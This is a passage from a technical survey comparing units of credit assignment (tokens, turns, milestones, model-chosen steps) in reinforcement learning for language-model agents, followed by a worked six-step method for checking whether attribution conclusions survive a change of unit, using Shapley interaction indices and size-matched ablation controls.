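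Ma, Sun and colleagues tested averaging over tokens and over actions with their method, FACTOR. FACTOR credits each action according to the change in estimated value, then divides that credit among the action's tokens without changing its average. They trained agents on three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (a simulated shop) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments). Changing only the averaging, from tokens to actions, raised mean success over three training runs from 90.3% to 92.0% on ALFWorld, from 80.4% to 82.4% on WebShop and from 45.1% to 48.9% on ScienceWorld. The ScienceWorld gain is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports 47.3% for one of the three token-averaged runs, which is too far from their 45.1% mean to fit the reported standard deviation of 1.1.

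Length also determines how much weight an agent's reasoning gets in training. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that commands to the environment made up only 3% to 15% of the tokens their agents wrote, and reasoning made up the rest. They reduced the weight of reasoning tokens and gave extra weight to command tokens that a reference model was uncertain about. With PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training method, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's final success rate on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 26.2% to 37.5%.

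They did this because a correlation they found depended on the unit. On Sokoban, the reference model's average uncertainty over command tokens had a rank correlation of 0.54 with how much the reward varied between attempts at the same puzzle. The correlation disappeared when they averaged over the whole response.

These results don't show that the reasoning contributed little to success. If an agent has already settled on pushing the box left in its reasoning, its chance of success has changed before the command begins, and the command's tokens have an advantage close to zero. Training can benefit from emphasising tokens that deserve little credit by this measure.

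*Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) credits each segment with the difference between the estimated values at its two boundaries. It then assigns this credit only to tokens at "cutpoints", on the grounds that they cause most of the change in value. Assigning the credit to every token would reward the same segment but train many more of its tokens.

### Discounting by token or by turn

Discounting multiplies a later reward by a factor below 1 for every unit of delay, so the choice of unit affects how fast credit fades. With a factor of 0.99 per token, a reward keeps 90% of its value across a 10-token turn and 40% across a 90-token turn. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (2024) shows that training on tokens and training on whole actions agree if there is no discounting within an action, and otherwise differ more as the number of tokens grows. *MARFT*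 (2025), a method for training several agents together, applies the environment's discount once between successive rewards, however many tokens the agents write.

PPO uses a similar factor, λ, when it estimates advantages from a critic. The estimate is usually a sum of later changes in value, each multiplied by λ once for every unit of distance. If λ is 0.95 and the units are tokens, a change 90 tokens later has a weight of 1%. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) applies λ only at the boundaries between segments. If those 90 tokens cross three boundaries, the weight is 86%.

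### The same progress signal at different units

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of units in agent training. It uses AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests across simulated apps and a program checks the result. In its example, a user wants an earlier wake-up alarm and all other alarms turned off. One agent only reads the list of alarms, while another changes the time and turns off one of the two other alarms. Both fail, so a method that uses only the final outcome treats them alike.

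ProCredit runs the checks after every turn. If Φ is the fraction passed, turn t earns

$$r_t = 0.5\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})$$

Each turn's credit combines a score for the whole attempt with the rewards from that turn onwards. The researchers also assigned the same progress signal to units other than turns. The table shows the percentage of ordinary test tasks completed by Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs without discounting.

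| Unit of credit | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempt, final outcome only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Whole attempt, with progress | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Milestone (turns grouped by the checks passed) | 64.7 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| Turn | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Token | 63.2 | 74.6 | 78.5 |

Assigning credit by turn scored 8.3 points higher than assigning it by token at 4B and 3.6 points higher at 9B, and the two were almost equal at 35B. The difference at 4B is large compared with the variation between runs. The difference at 9B is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3.2 points, so it could easily be chance.

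The comparison between turns and tokens uses the same model, tasks and progress signal for both. However, the token version has no information about which tokens mattered. It spreads each turn's reward evenly across its tokens, so later tokens have less of that reward still to come. Dividing the reward this way didn't help, but a method that estimated the value of each token could do better or worse.

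The turn version also doesn't measure each turn's own contribution, because a turn's credit includes all later progress. Reading the list of alarms therefore gets as much credit as changing the time on the next turn. This is useful for training if reading the list made the change possible, but an irrelevant query in the same position would get the same credit.

Discounting had a larger effect than the choice between turns and tokens. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, ProCredit completed 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1% of tasks, a loss of about 3, 10 and 13 points. Early turns received less credit in longer attempts, so the 4B and 9B models learned to finish sooner and failed more of the harder tasks. The milestone method normally uses this discount, and with it the 35B model completed only 57.0% of tasks, compared with 75.0% for whole attempts. Without discounting, the two units perform nearly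 equally, so comparing only these two figures would wrongly suggest that milestones are a much worse unit.

### Steps that the model chooses

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) let the model mark where each reasoning step ends. They argue that tokens are too fine a unit for assigning credit from a single final reward, and that boundaries the model didn't choose may split a thought.

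When an attempt fails, SRPO prompts the model to identify its first wrong step. SRPO then returns to the point just before that step, samples four new continuations and compares their rewards. Training applies only to the tokens after the reset. A control method, RRPO, does the same from a randomly chosen step.

In theory, targeting can save a lot of sampling. If only a fraction p of states offer a better action, the average improvement over random states is p times the average over those states. Detecting this smaller effect takes 1/p² times as many samples, so if p is 0.1, random resets could need 100 times as many.

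When every method had eight attempts per problem, SRPO had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B and on six for OLMo-3-7B. On StrategyQA, which tests multi-step reasoning, Qwen scored 74.9% with SRPO, 69.6% with random resets and 69.5% with GRPO, a standard method that gives every token in an attempt the same credit. But SRPO didn't help with the kind of olympiad problem used in training, where Qwen solved 26.0% before training and 25.5% after.

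SRPO and RRPO use the same steps, so comparing them isolates the effect of the choice of reset point. The comparison doesn't test whether steps chosen by the model are better units than sentences or fixed blocks of tokens. Samanta and colleagues also compared SRPO with a method that cuts text at other points, but that method also samples its continuations differently, so any difference in results can't be attributed to the cut points alone.

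The model often misidentified where its errors began. On coding problems, Claude Opus 4.5 judged that about half of the resets came too late, leaving at least one mistake in place. When a reset came early enough, at least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when it came too late. Even so, SRPO reached the same success rates on these problems two to three times faster than GRPO or random resets.

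### Combining turns and tokens

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, use both units at once. A critic predicts the reward before each turn and before each token. The turn's advantage sets the average credit of its tokens, and the token advantages adjust credit around that average:

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j}-\overline{A}^{\,\text{token}}_k\right)$$

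Here k is the turn, j is the token, the bar marks an average over the turn's tokens, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Subtracting the average keeps the token credits from changing the turn's overall level, which the turn's advantage already sets.

They compared several combinations on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of 500 tasks completed.

| Credit used to train the agent | Critic learned both units | Critic learned only that unit |
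|---|---|---|
| Token | 67.4% | 44.8% |
| Turn | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| Turn plus token, without subtracting the average | 55.0% | – |
| Turn plus token, with the average subtracted | 72.8% | – |

Whether giving credit by token or by turn worked better depended on how the researchers trained the critic. Tokens scored 7.6 points higher when the critic learned both units, but turns scored 23.2 points higher when it learned only the unit in use. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

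With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA completed 95.5% of tasks on ALFWorld, 76.0% on WebShop and 52.2% on ScienceWorld. The best single-unit version that Chen and colleagues trained completed 94.3%, 74.8% and 50.7%. The single-unit versions used a full-size critic, while VETTA used a much smaller one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit. Chen and colleagues also set α separately for each benchmark. With the smaller model, raising α from 1 to 3 increased task completion on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but lowered it on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%.

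With VETTA's settings, every token in a turn shares the same later reward, so the token adjustment depends only on the critic's predictions before each token. It therefore doesn't estimate what each token contributed to a particular attempt. In the bridge example, the predictions before "open", "result" and "2" are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.60, which average about 0.57. If α is 1, the adjustments are +0.07, −0.03 and −0.03. The token "2" gets a negative adjustment even though it raised the chance of success by 0.30. The model can still learn the token's value over many attempts, because attempts with a different token there will succeed less often.

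### Better training is not proof of truer credit

Giving every token the same credit can still train a model correctly on average. Irrelevant tokens appear in both successful and failed attempts, so their updates tend to cancel out. Finer credit can speed up learning by reducing the noise from these updates, but so can other changes, and a higher success rate doesn't show which change caused it.

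As a control, Ma, Sun and colleagues randomly shuffled FACTOR's credits among the actions of each attempt. Success fell by 4.0 points on ScienceWorld and 1.2 on ALFWorld, but on WebShop it was 82.5% with shuffled credits and 82.4% with the original ones. Giving all actions in an attempt equal credit lowered WebShop success to 80.5%. So unequal credits seemed to help on WebShop even when they were assigned to the wrong actions.

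Changing the credited tokens tests the attribution more directly. In 500 ALFWorld actions with positive credit, the researchers replaced the quarter of tokens with the largest shares of credit, using words of the same part of speech and similar frequency, and let the agent continue. The average reward fell by 13.7 percentage points more than when they replaced the quarter with the smallest shares. The gap was still 10.2 points when they compared tokens that were equally probable under the model. But the change in reward distinguished high-share from low-share tokens with an AUROC of only 0.65, so the shares give some indication of which tokens matter on average, but much less for any single action.

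## Testing whether a conclusion survives a change of unit

Most of the reversals described so far came to light because researchers scored one system with two kinds of unit. An analyst who has only one set of scores can run the same check deliberately, in six steps. This passage has three paragraphs of two sentences each:

> (s1) The Harrow footbridge opened in 1934. (s2) The northern span is 50 metres long.
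>
> (s3) The southern span is 40 metres long. (s4) A plaque gives 1934 as the year of opening.
>
> (s5) The deck is oak, and volunteers oil the oak planks every spring. (s6) Anglers fish from the bank underneath.

A user asks when the bridge opened, how long it is and what the deck is made of. The model replies that it opened in 1934, is 90 metres long and has an oak deck. Let v be the log-probability of this reply, counted from its value with no passage at all, and suppose that

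$$v(S) = 4\,[s_1 \text{ or } s_4] + 5\,[s_2 \text{ and } s_3] + 1\,[s_5]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if S contains the sentences it names and 0 otherwise. Either s1 or s4 supplies the year, working out the length requires both spans, and the model could almost have guessed the oak. The full passage gives v = 10. Deleting s1 through s6 one at a time lowers v by 0, 5, 5, 0, 1 and 0, so the analyst concludes that the sentence about the deck mattered more than the sentences about the year.

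### Step 1: write down the claim and the partitions

That conclusion could mean that the deck sentence mattered more than each year sentence or more than both together. Before running anything else, the analyst should write down the intended meaning, the units, the removal method, the outcome and the result that would count against the claim. Here the analyst means both together, so the claim fails if removing both year sentences affects the outcome more than removing the deck sentence.

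The criteria for choosing a first unit usually allow several partitions. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping inputs and that it may be worth explaining the same prediction with several groupings. They suggest grouping either by practical meaning or by statistical dependence. A small pilot can narrow the options. Tang and colleagues compared words with sentences on ten conversations from each of their two sets, then used sentences for all their experiments.

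### Step 2: repeat with a coarser and a finer partition

In this passage, paragraphs are the natural coarser units and clauses the finer ones. Only s5 has two clauses, and either is enough to establish that the deck is oak. Before seeing any scores, a reader could also group the sentences by meaning into those about the year (s1 and s4), those about the length (s2 and s3) and the rest.

| Partition | Leave-one-out scores | Sum |
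|---|---|---|
| Clauses: s1, s2, s3, s4, two halves of s5, s6 | 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Sentences | 0, 5, 5, 0, 1, 0 | 11 |
| Paragraphs: (s1 s2), (s3 s4), (s5 s6) | 5, 5, 1 | 11 |
| Meaning: (s1 s4), (s2 s3), (s5 s6) | 4, 5, 1 | 10 |

The claim that the deck outranks the year holds only when the units are sentences. When the units are clauses, both score zero. When the text is grouped by meaning, the year scores 4 and the deck scores 1.

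Removing one paragraph at a time can't test the claim, because deleting either paragraph that mentions the year leaves the year in the other one. Each paragraph's score of 5, which also seems to contradict the claim, comes entirely from the lengths of the spans.

### Step 3: compare the two scores for each group

The next step is to compare each group's score when it is removed as one unit with the sum of its members' individual scores. For the three groups formed by meaning, the members' scores add up to 0, 10 and 1, while the groups score 4, 5 and 1. The first group scores more than the sum of its members, which shows redundancy, and the second scores less, which shows synergy.

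For the paragraphs, the sentence scores add up to 5, 5 and 1, matching the group scores. Some sentences still interact, but under leave-one-out the comparison detects only interactions within a group, and the sentences in each interacting pair are in different paragraphs.

The Shapley values of the sentences are 2, 2.5, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0, which already rank each year sentence above the deck. Under both groupings, the values within each group add up to the score the group gets when treated as one unit, because every interaction here involves only two sentences. So an analyst who uses Shapley values can't rely on comparing these sums with the group scores to find the interacting pairs.

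Another common check is whether the scores add up to the total effect of 10. Of the sentences, paragraphs and groups by meaning, only the groups by meaning pass. In terms of the Harsanyi dividends λ introduced earlier, the leave-one-out scores miss the total by

$$\sum_i \mathrm{LOO}_i - \left[v(N)-v(\varnothing)\right] = \sum_{T \neq \varnothing} (|T|-1)\,\lambda_T$$

because every unit in a set T gets the whole of that set's dividend. With sentences as units, the scores leave out the 4 for the year and count the 5 for the length twice. These errors of −4 and +5 partly cancel, leaving a discrepancy of only 1. With clauses, the redundant halves of s5 add an error of −1, and the sum is exactly 10. The clause scores pass the check even though they contain three errors and give no credit to the year or the deck.

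A better check compares how much each unit adds to v alone with how much v drops when that unit is removed. The two are guaranteed to match only when units don't interact. *Shapley Sets* (2023) puts interacting inputs into the same group, so that each group's Shapley value equals its value with everything else absent. The groups by meaning add 4, 5 and 1 alone, and removing each one lowers v by the same amount. Among the clauses, s1 adds 4 alone, but removing it doesn't change v, while s2 adds nothing alone, but removing it lowers v by 5. This check takes one extra run per unit, plus one with everything removed.

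Interactions of opposite sign can still cancel inside a coarse unit. Each of the first two paragraphs adds 4 on its own, and removing it subtracts 5, so the gap is only 1. If the length had been worth 4 instead of 5, there would have been no gap.

### Step 4: remove suspected pairs together

Sentences are worth testing together if they state the same fact, if one refers back to the other, or if the answer combines numbers from both. Deleting s1 and s4 together lowers v by 4, although their separate scores add up to 0. Deleting s2 and s3 together lowers v by 5, although their separate scores add up to 10. Testing all 15 pairs would take only 15 more runs.

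These tests work best on fine units. Deleting the first two paragraphs together lowers v by 9, and their separate scores add up to 10. The paragraphs look almost independent because the difference is small, but it is small because the redundancy and the synergy again nearly cancel.

Deleting sentences in pairs also misses information that appears more than twice. If a third sentence gave the year, deleting any two of the three would have no effect. The analyst should therefore delete all the suspected copies together, or delete the main one and score the others again, as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads.

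### When there are too many pairs

The interaction between two units often depends on what else is present. For units i and j and a set T of other units, it is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T)$$

This is what i adds when j is present minus what i adds when j is absent. An *interaction index* averages it over the possible sets T. The *Shapley interaction index* gives each size of T equal weight:

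$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

where t is the number of units in T. The Banzhaf version gives every set T equal weight. In the bridge passage, both give −4 for s1 and s4, +5 for s2 and s3, and 0 for every other pair. Unlike the check on the total, they keep the redundancy and the synergy apart.

The index also connects single scores to group scores. *Derivative of functions over lattices* (2007) describes a rule that a pair's importance equals the sum of its members' importances, each measured with the other absent, plus their interaction. This gives 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 for the year sentences and 0 + 0 + 5 = 5 for the length sentences.

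*Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that Shapley interaction indices don't divide up the total, because the single Shapley values already add up to it. In the bridge passage, adding the interactions to the single values would give 11 instead of the total.

Sentences can also interact strongly when their index is zero. In the earlier example where any two of three sentences are enough, each pair's interaction is +12 without the third sentence and −12 with it, so every pair has an index of zero. Only the three-way interaction shows that the sentences interact.

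Exact indices require every subset of units, so researchers estimate them. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, rely on the fact that only a few interactions usually matter and that these tend to involve few units. To see how the method works, let p be +1 for a sentence that is present and −1 for one that is missing. The value function of the bridge passage is then

$$v = 4.75 + p_1 + p_4 - p_1p_4 + 1.25\,(p_2+p_3+p_2p_3) + 0.5\,p_5$$

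Six sentences allow 64 such terms, but only eight are non-zero. SPEX removes units in patterns that combine many candidate terms into a few measured sums. Because large terms are rare, many of these sums contain at most one large term. SPEX then shifts the removal patterns. Each shift either reverses the term's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which units the term contains. The sequence of signs identifies those units, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.

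The method uses these terms instead of dividends because noise affects them less. The dividend of a five-unit set adds and subtracts 32 values of v, so independent errors of equal size in those values produce an error about 5.7 times as large in the dividend. The coefficients in the formula above are averages over all the runs, which reduces the noise.

On long inputs, Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, predicted the effect of unseen removals up to 20% more accurately than methods that score each unit separately. For one question about a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. But SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and it needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 units.

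Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that when a set of units has a large term, its smaller subsets usually do too, as in the formula for the bridge passage. Their method, *ProxySPEX*, uses this pattern to cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. It removes random sets of units and trains decision trees to predict the results, because trees learn this kind of structure easily, then extracts the interactions from the trees. In their tests, it predicted the results of unseen removals about 15% to 25% better than an additive model did. This took between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs for n units, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 units.

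Testing all 4,950 pairs of 100 units directly takes 5,051 runs, including the single removals and the full input, so ProxySPEX may save few runs at this size. However, it can also find interactions among three or more units. It works less well when a large interaction occurs without large terms for smaller subsets of the same units. For example, removing either of two words alone might reverse an answer, while removing both restores it.

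A newer method, ProxySHAP, extracts the indices from trees more efficiently. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) report lower errors for ProxySHAP than for ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. ProxySHAP can also estimate and correct the trees' errors, but this adds noise. They recommend the correction mainly when there are fewer than 30 units, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of units and k is the number in each interaction. For three-way interactions among 100 units, that means far more than 10,000 runs.

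An analyst can check a proposed interaction by changing its units together, whichever method proposed it. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly about 92% of the time. Shapley scores attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing that word with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little. SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Replacing all four words with synonyms nearly eliminated the errors.

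### Step 5: compare with random groups of equal size

Changing four words disturbs a prompt more than changing one, whichever words they are. To show that a particular group of four matters, an experimenter would also need to replace other sets of four words. These control sets should match the group in anything else that could affect the damage, such as length, position or type of unit.

The comparison also has to match the claim. A claim that a group of sentences is important should be judged by how much v falls when the whole group is deleted. A claim that the sentences are redundant requires that this drop exceed the sum of the drops from deleting each sentence alone. Deleting both year sentences lowers v by 4. The other 14 pairs lower it by 3.6 on average, and nine of them lower it by at least 5, so the year sentences don't stand out as important. But they are the only pair that meets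 the requirement for redundancy.

Removing groups with the same number of parts can disturb a model by different amounts. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) matched the size of the disturbance itself. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process parts of an image in sequence. The smallest version has six of each.

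Kousar and Zia ablated a block by replacing its output with an average, which adds a list of changes to the residual stream. For the control, they shuffled that list and added it at the same place, which made the control exactly as large as the real ablation but unrelated to what the block computed. They repeated this with ten shuffles and tested every version on 50,000 images.

When Kousar and Zia removed several blocks, the choice of shuffle mattered. Changes from different blocks may point in similar directions and reinforce one another, and separate shuffles destroy this alignment. They therefore added a stricter control that used the same shuffle for all the removed blocks in a stage of the network. The table shows the resulting drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

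| Blocks removed | Real ablation | Control, separate shuffles | Control, shared shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention block L2B4 | 1.13 | 1.29 | – |
| All six attention blocks | 20.6 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Removing L2B4 caused the largest drop of any single block, so it would rank as the most important block in an ordinary ablation study. That rank seems to reflect the block's sensitive position in the network rather than the loss of what it computes, because meaningless changes of the same size did at least as much damage.

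Removing blocks in groups gives a different result. Removing all six attention blocks together did seven times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, and far more than either control. Removing one block at a time hardly reveals the information they carry together. Kousar and Zia conclude that a group of blocks of the same type is a better unit for this model than a single block.

Using a shared shuffle as a stricter control changed the conclusion about pairs. For the four pairs of attention blocks that interacted most strongly, separate shuffles produced almost no interaction, which made the real interactions seem specific to what the blocks computed. With a shared shuffle, only one of these pairs still interacted more strongly than its control.

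Two classifiers that use only attention served as a check that the method could detect real content. Some blocks did up to 4.2 points more damage than their controls in one classifier and up to 1.0 in the other. The contrast with MambaVision is less sharp when measured relative to the damage each model suffers. On a scale from 0 (the controls reproduce all the damage) to about 1, the smallest MambaVision scored 0.20, and the attention-only classifiers scored 0.24 and 0.91. MambaVision's blocks therefore have little effect individually, but the share of that effect that depends on their content is not unusually small. The group results also can't separate the effect of a block's type from that of its depth, because the Mamba blocks always come first within a stage.

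### Step 6: report the claim with its unit

The original claim about the bridge passage needs rewriting. An accurate version would be:

Deleting the deck sentence lowered the log-probability of the reply by 1. Deleting either of the two sentences about the year had no effect, but deleting both lowered the log-probability by 4. The deck ranked above the year only when the units were single sentences.

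This version keeps the original finding, which is useful to an editor who can delete only one sentence. It also keeps readers from concluding that the model didn't use the year. If a partition couldn't test the claim, as with the paragraphs here, researchers should say so instead of counting it as evidence for or against the claim.

### How the test can mislead

Noise can create or hide a reversal. A leave-one-out score compares two measurements, while a pair's interaction combines four, so it takes twice as many runs per measurement to reach the same precision. Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, about 250 of 4,950 pairs would appear to interact even if none did. Kousar and Zia corrected for this when they tested all 66 pairs of blocks, and nine interactions remained significant.

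Controls are noisy too. In one attention-only classifier, removing the first block seemed to do 1.65 points more damage than its control with one shuffle, but 0.32 points more with ten.

Failing to find a difference between two partitions doesn't show that they agree, since the study may have been too noisy to detect one. The analyst should decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin. Kousar and Zia set a margin of 0.10 points after a pilot but before their main runs. After seeing the first results, they added a second margin, relative to the damage, which they advise treating as descriptive only.

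Thresholds can change the size of a finding, and sometimes its direction. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, median neuron reuse was 3.9% when a neuron had to appear in at least half of the example circuits. When the requirement rose to 85%, neuron reuse fell to practically zero, while average reuse for attention heads and MLP blocks was still 61%. The contrast between fine and coarse units therefore holds at both thresholds. Varying each threshold separately from the unit helps an analyst avoid mistaking the effect of one for the other.

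A conclusion also needs to be tested with different outcome measures. Removing one MambaVision block did more damage than its control when Kousar and Zia measured accuracy, but less when they measured the log-probability of the correct answer. If a study changes both the unit and the outcome measure, either change could reverse the conclusion.

Choosing partitions after seeing the scores is the easiest way to get a misleading result. There are 15 ways to divide the six sentences of the bridge passage into three pairs. In six of them, the pair containing the deck sentence ranks first because it also contains one of the spans. An analyst who wanted to defend the original claim could report one of those six as a robustness check.

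An analyst with many prompts can use half to choose the groups and the other half to test the claim. If there is only one passage, someone who hasn't seen the scores can group its sentences by meaning instead. The analyst can also draw partitions at random and report how often the claim holds, leaving out any partition that puts one of the compared units in the same group as another important unit.
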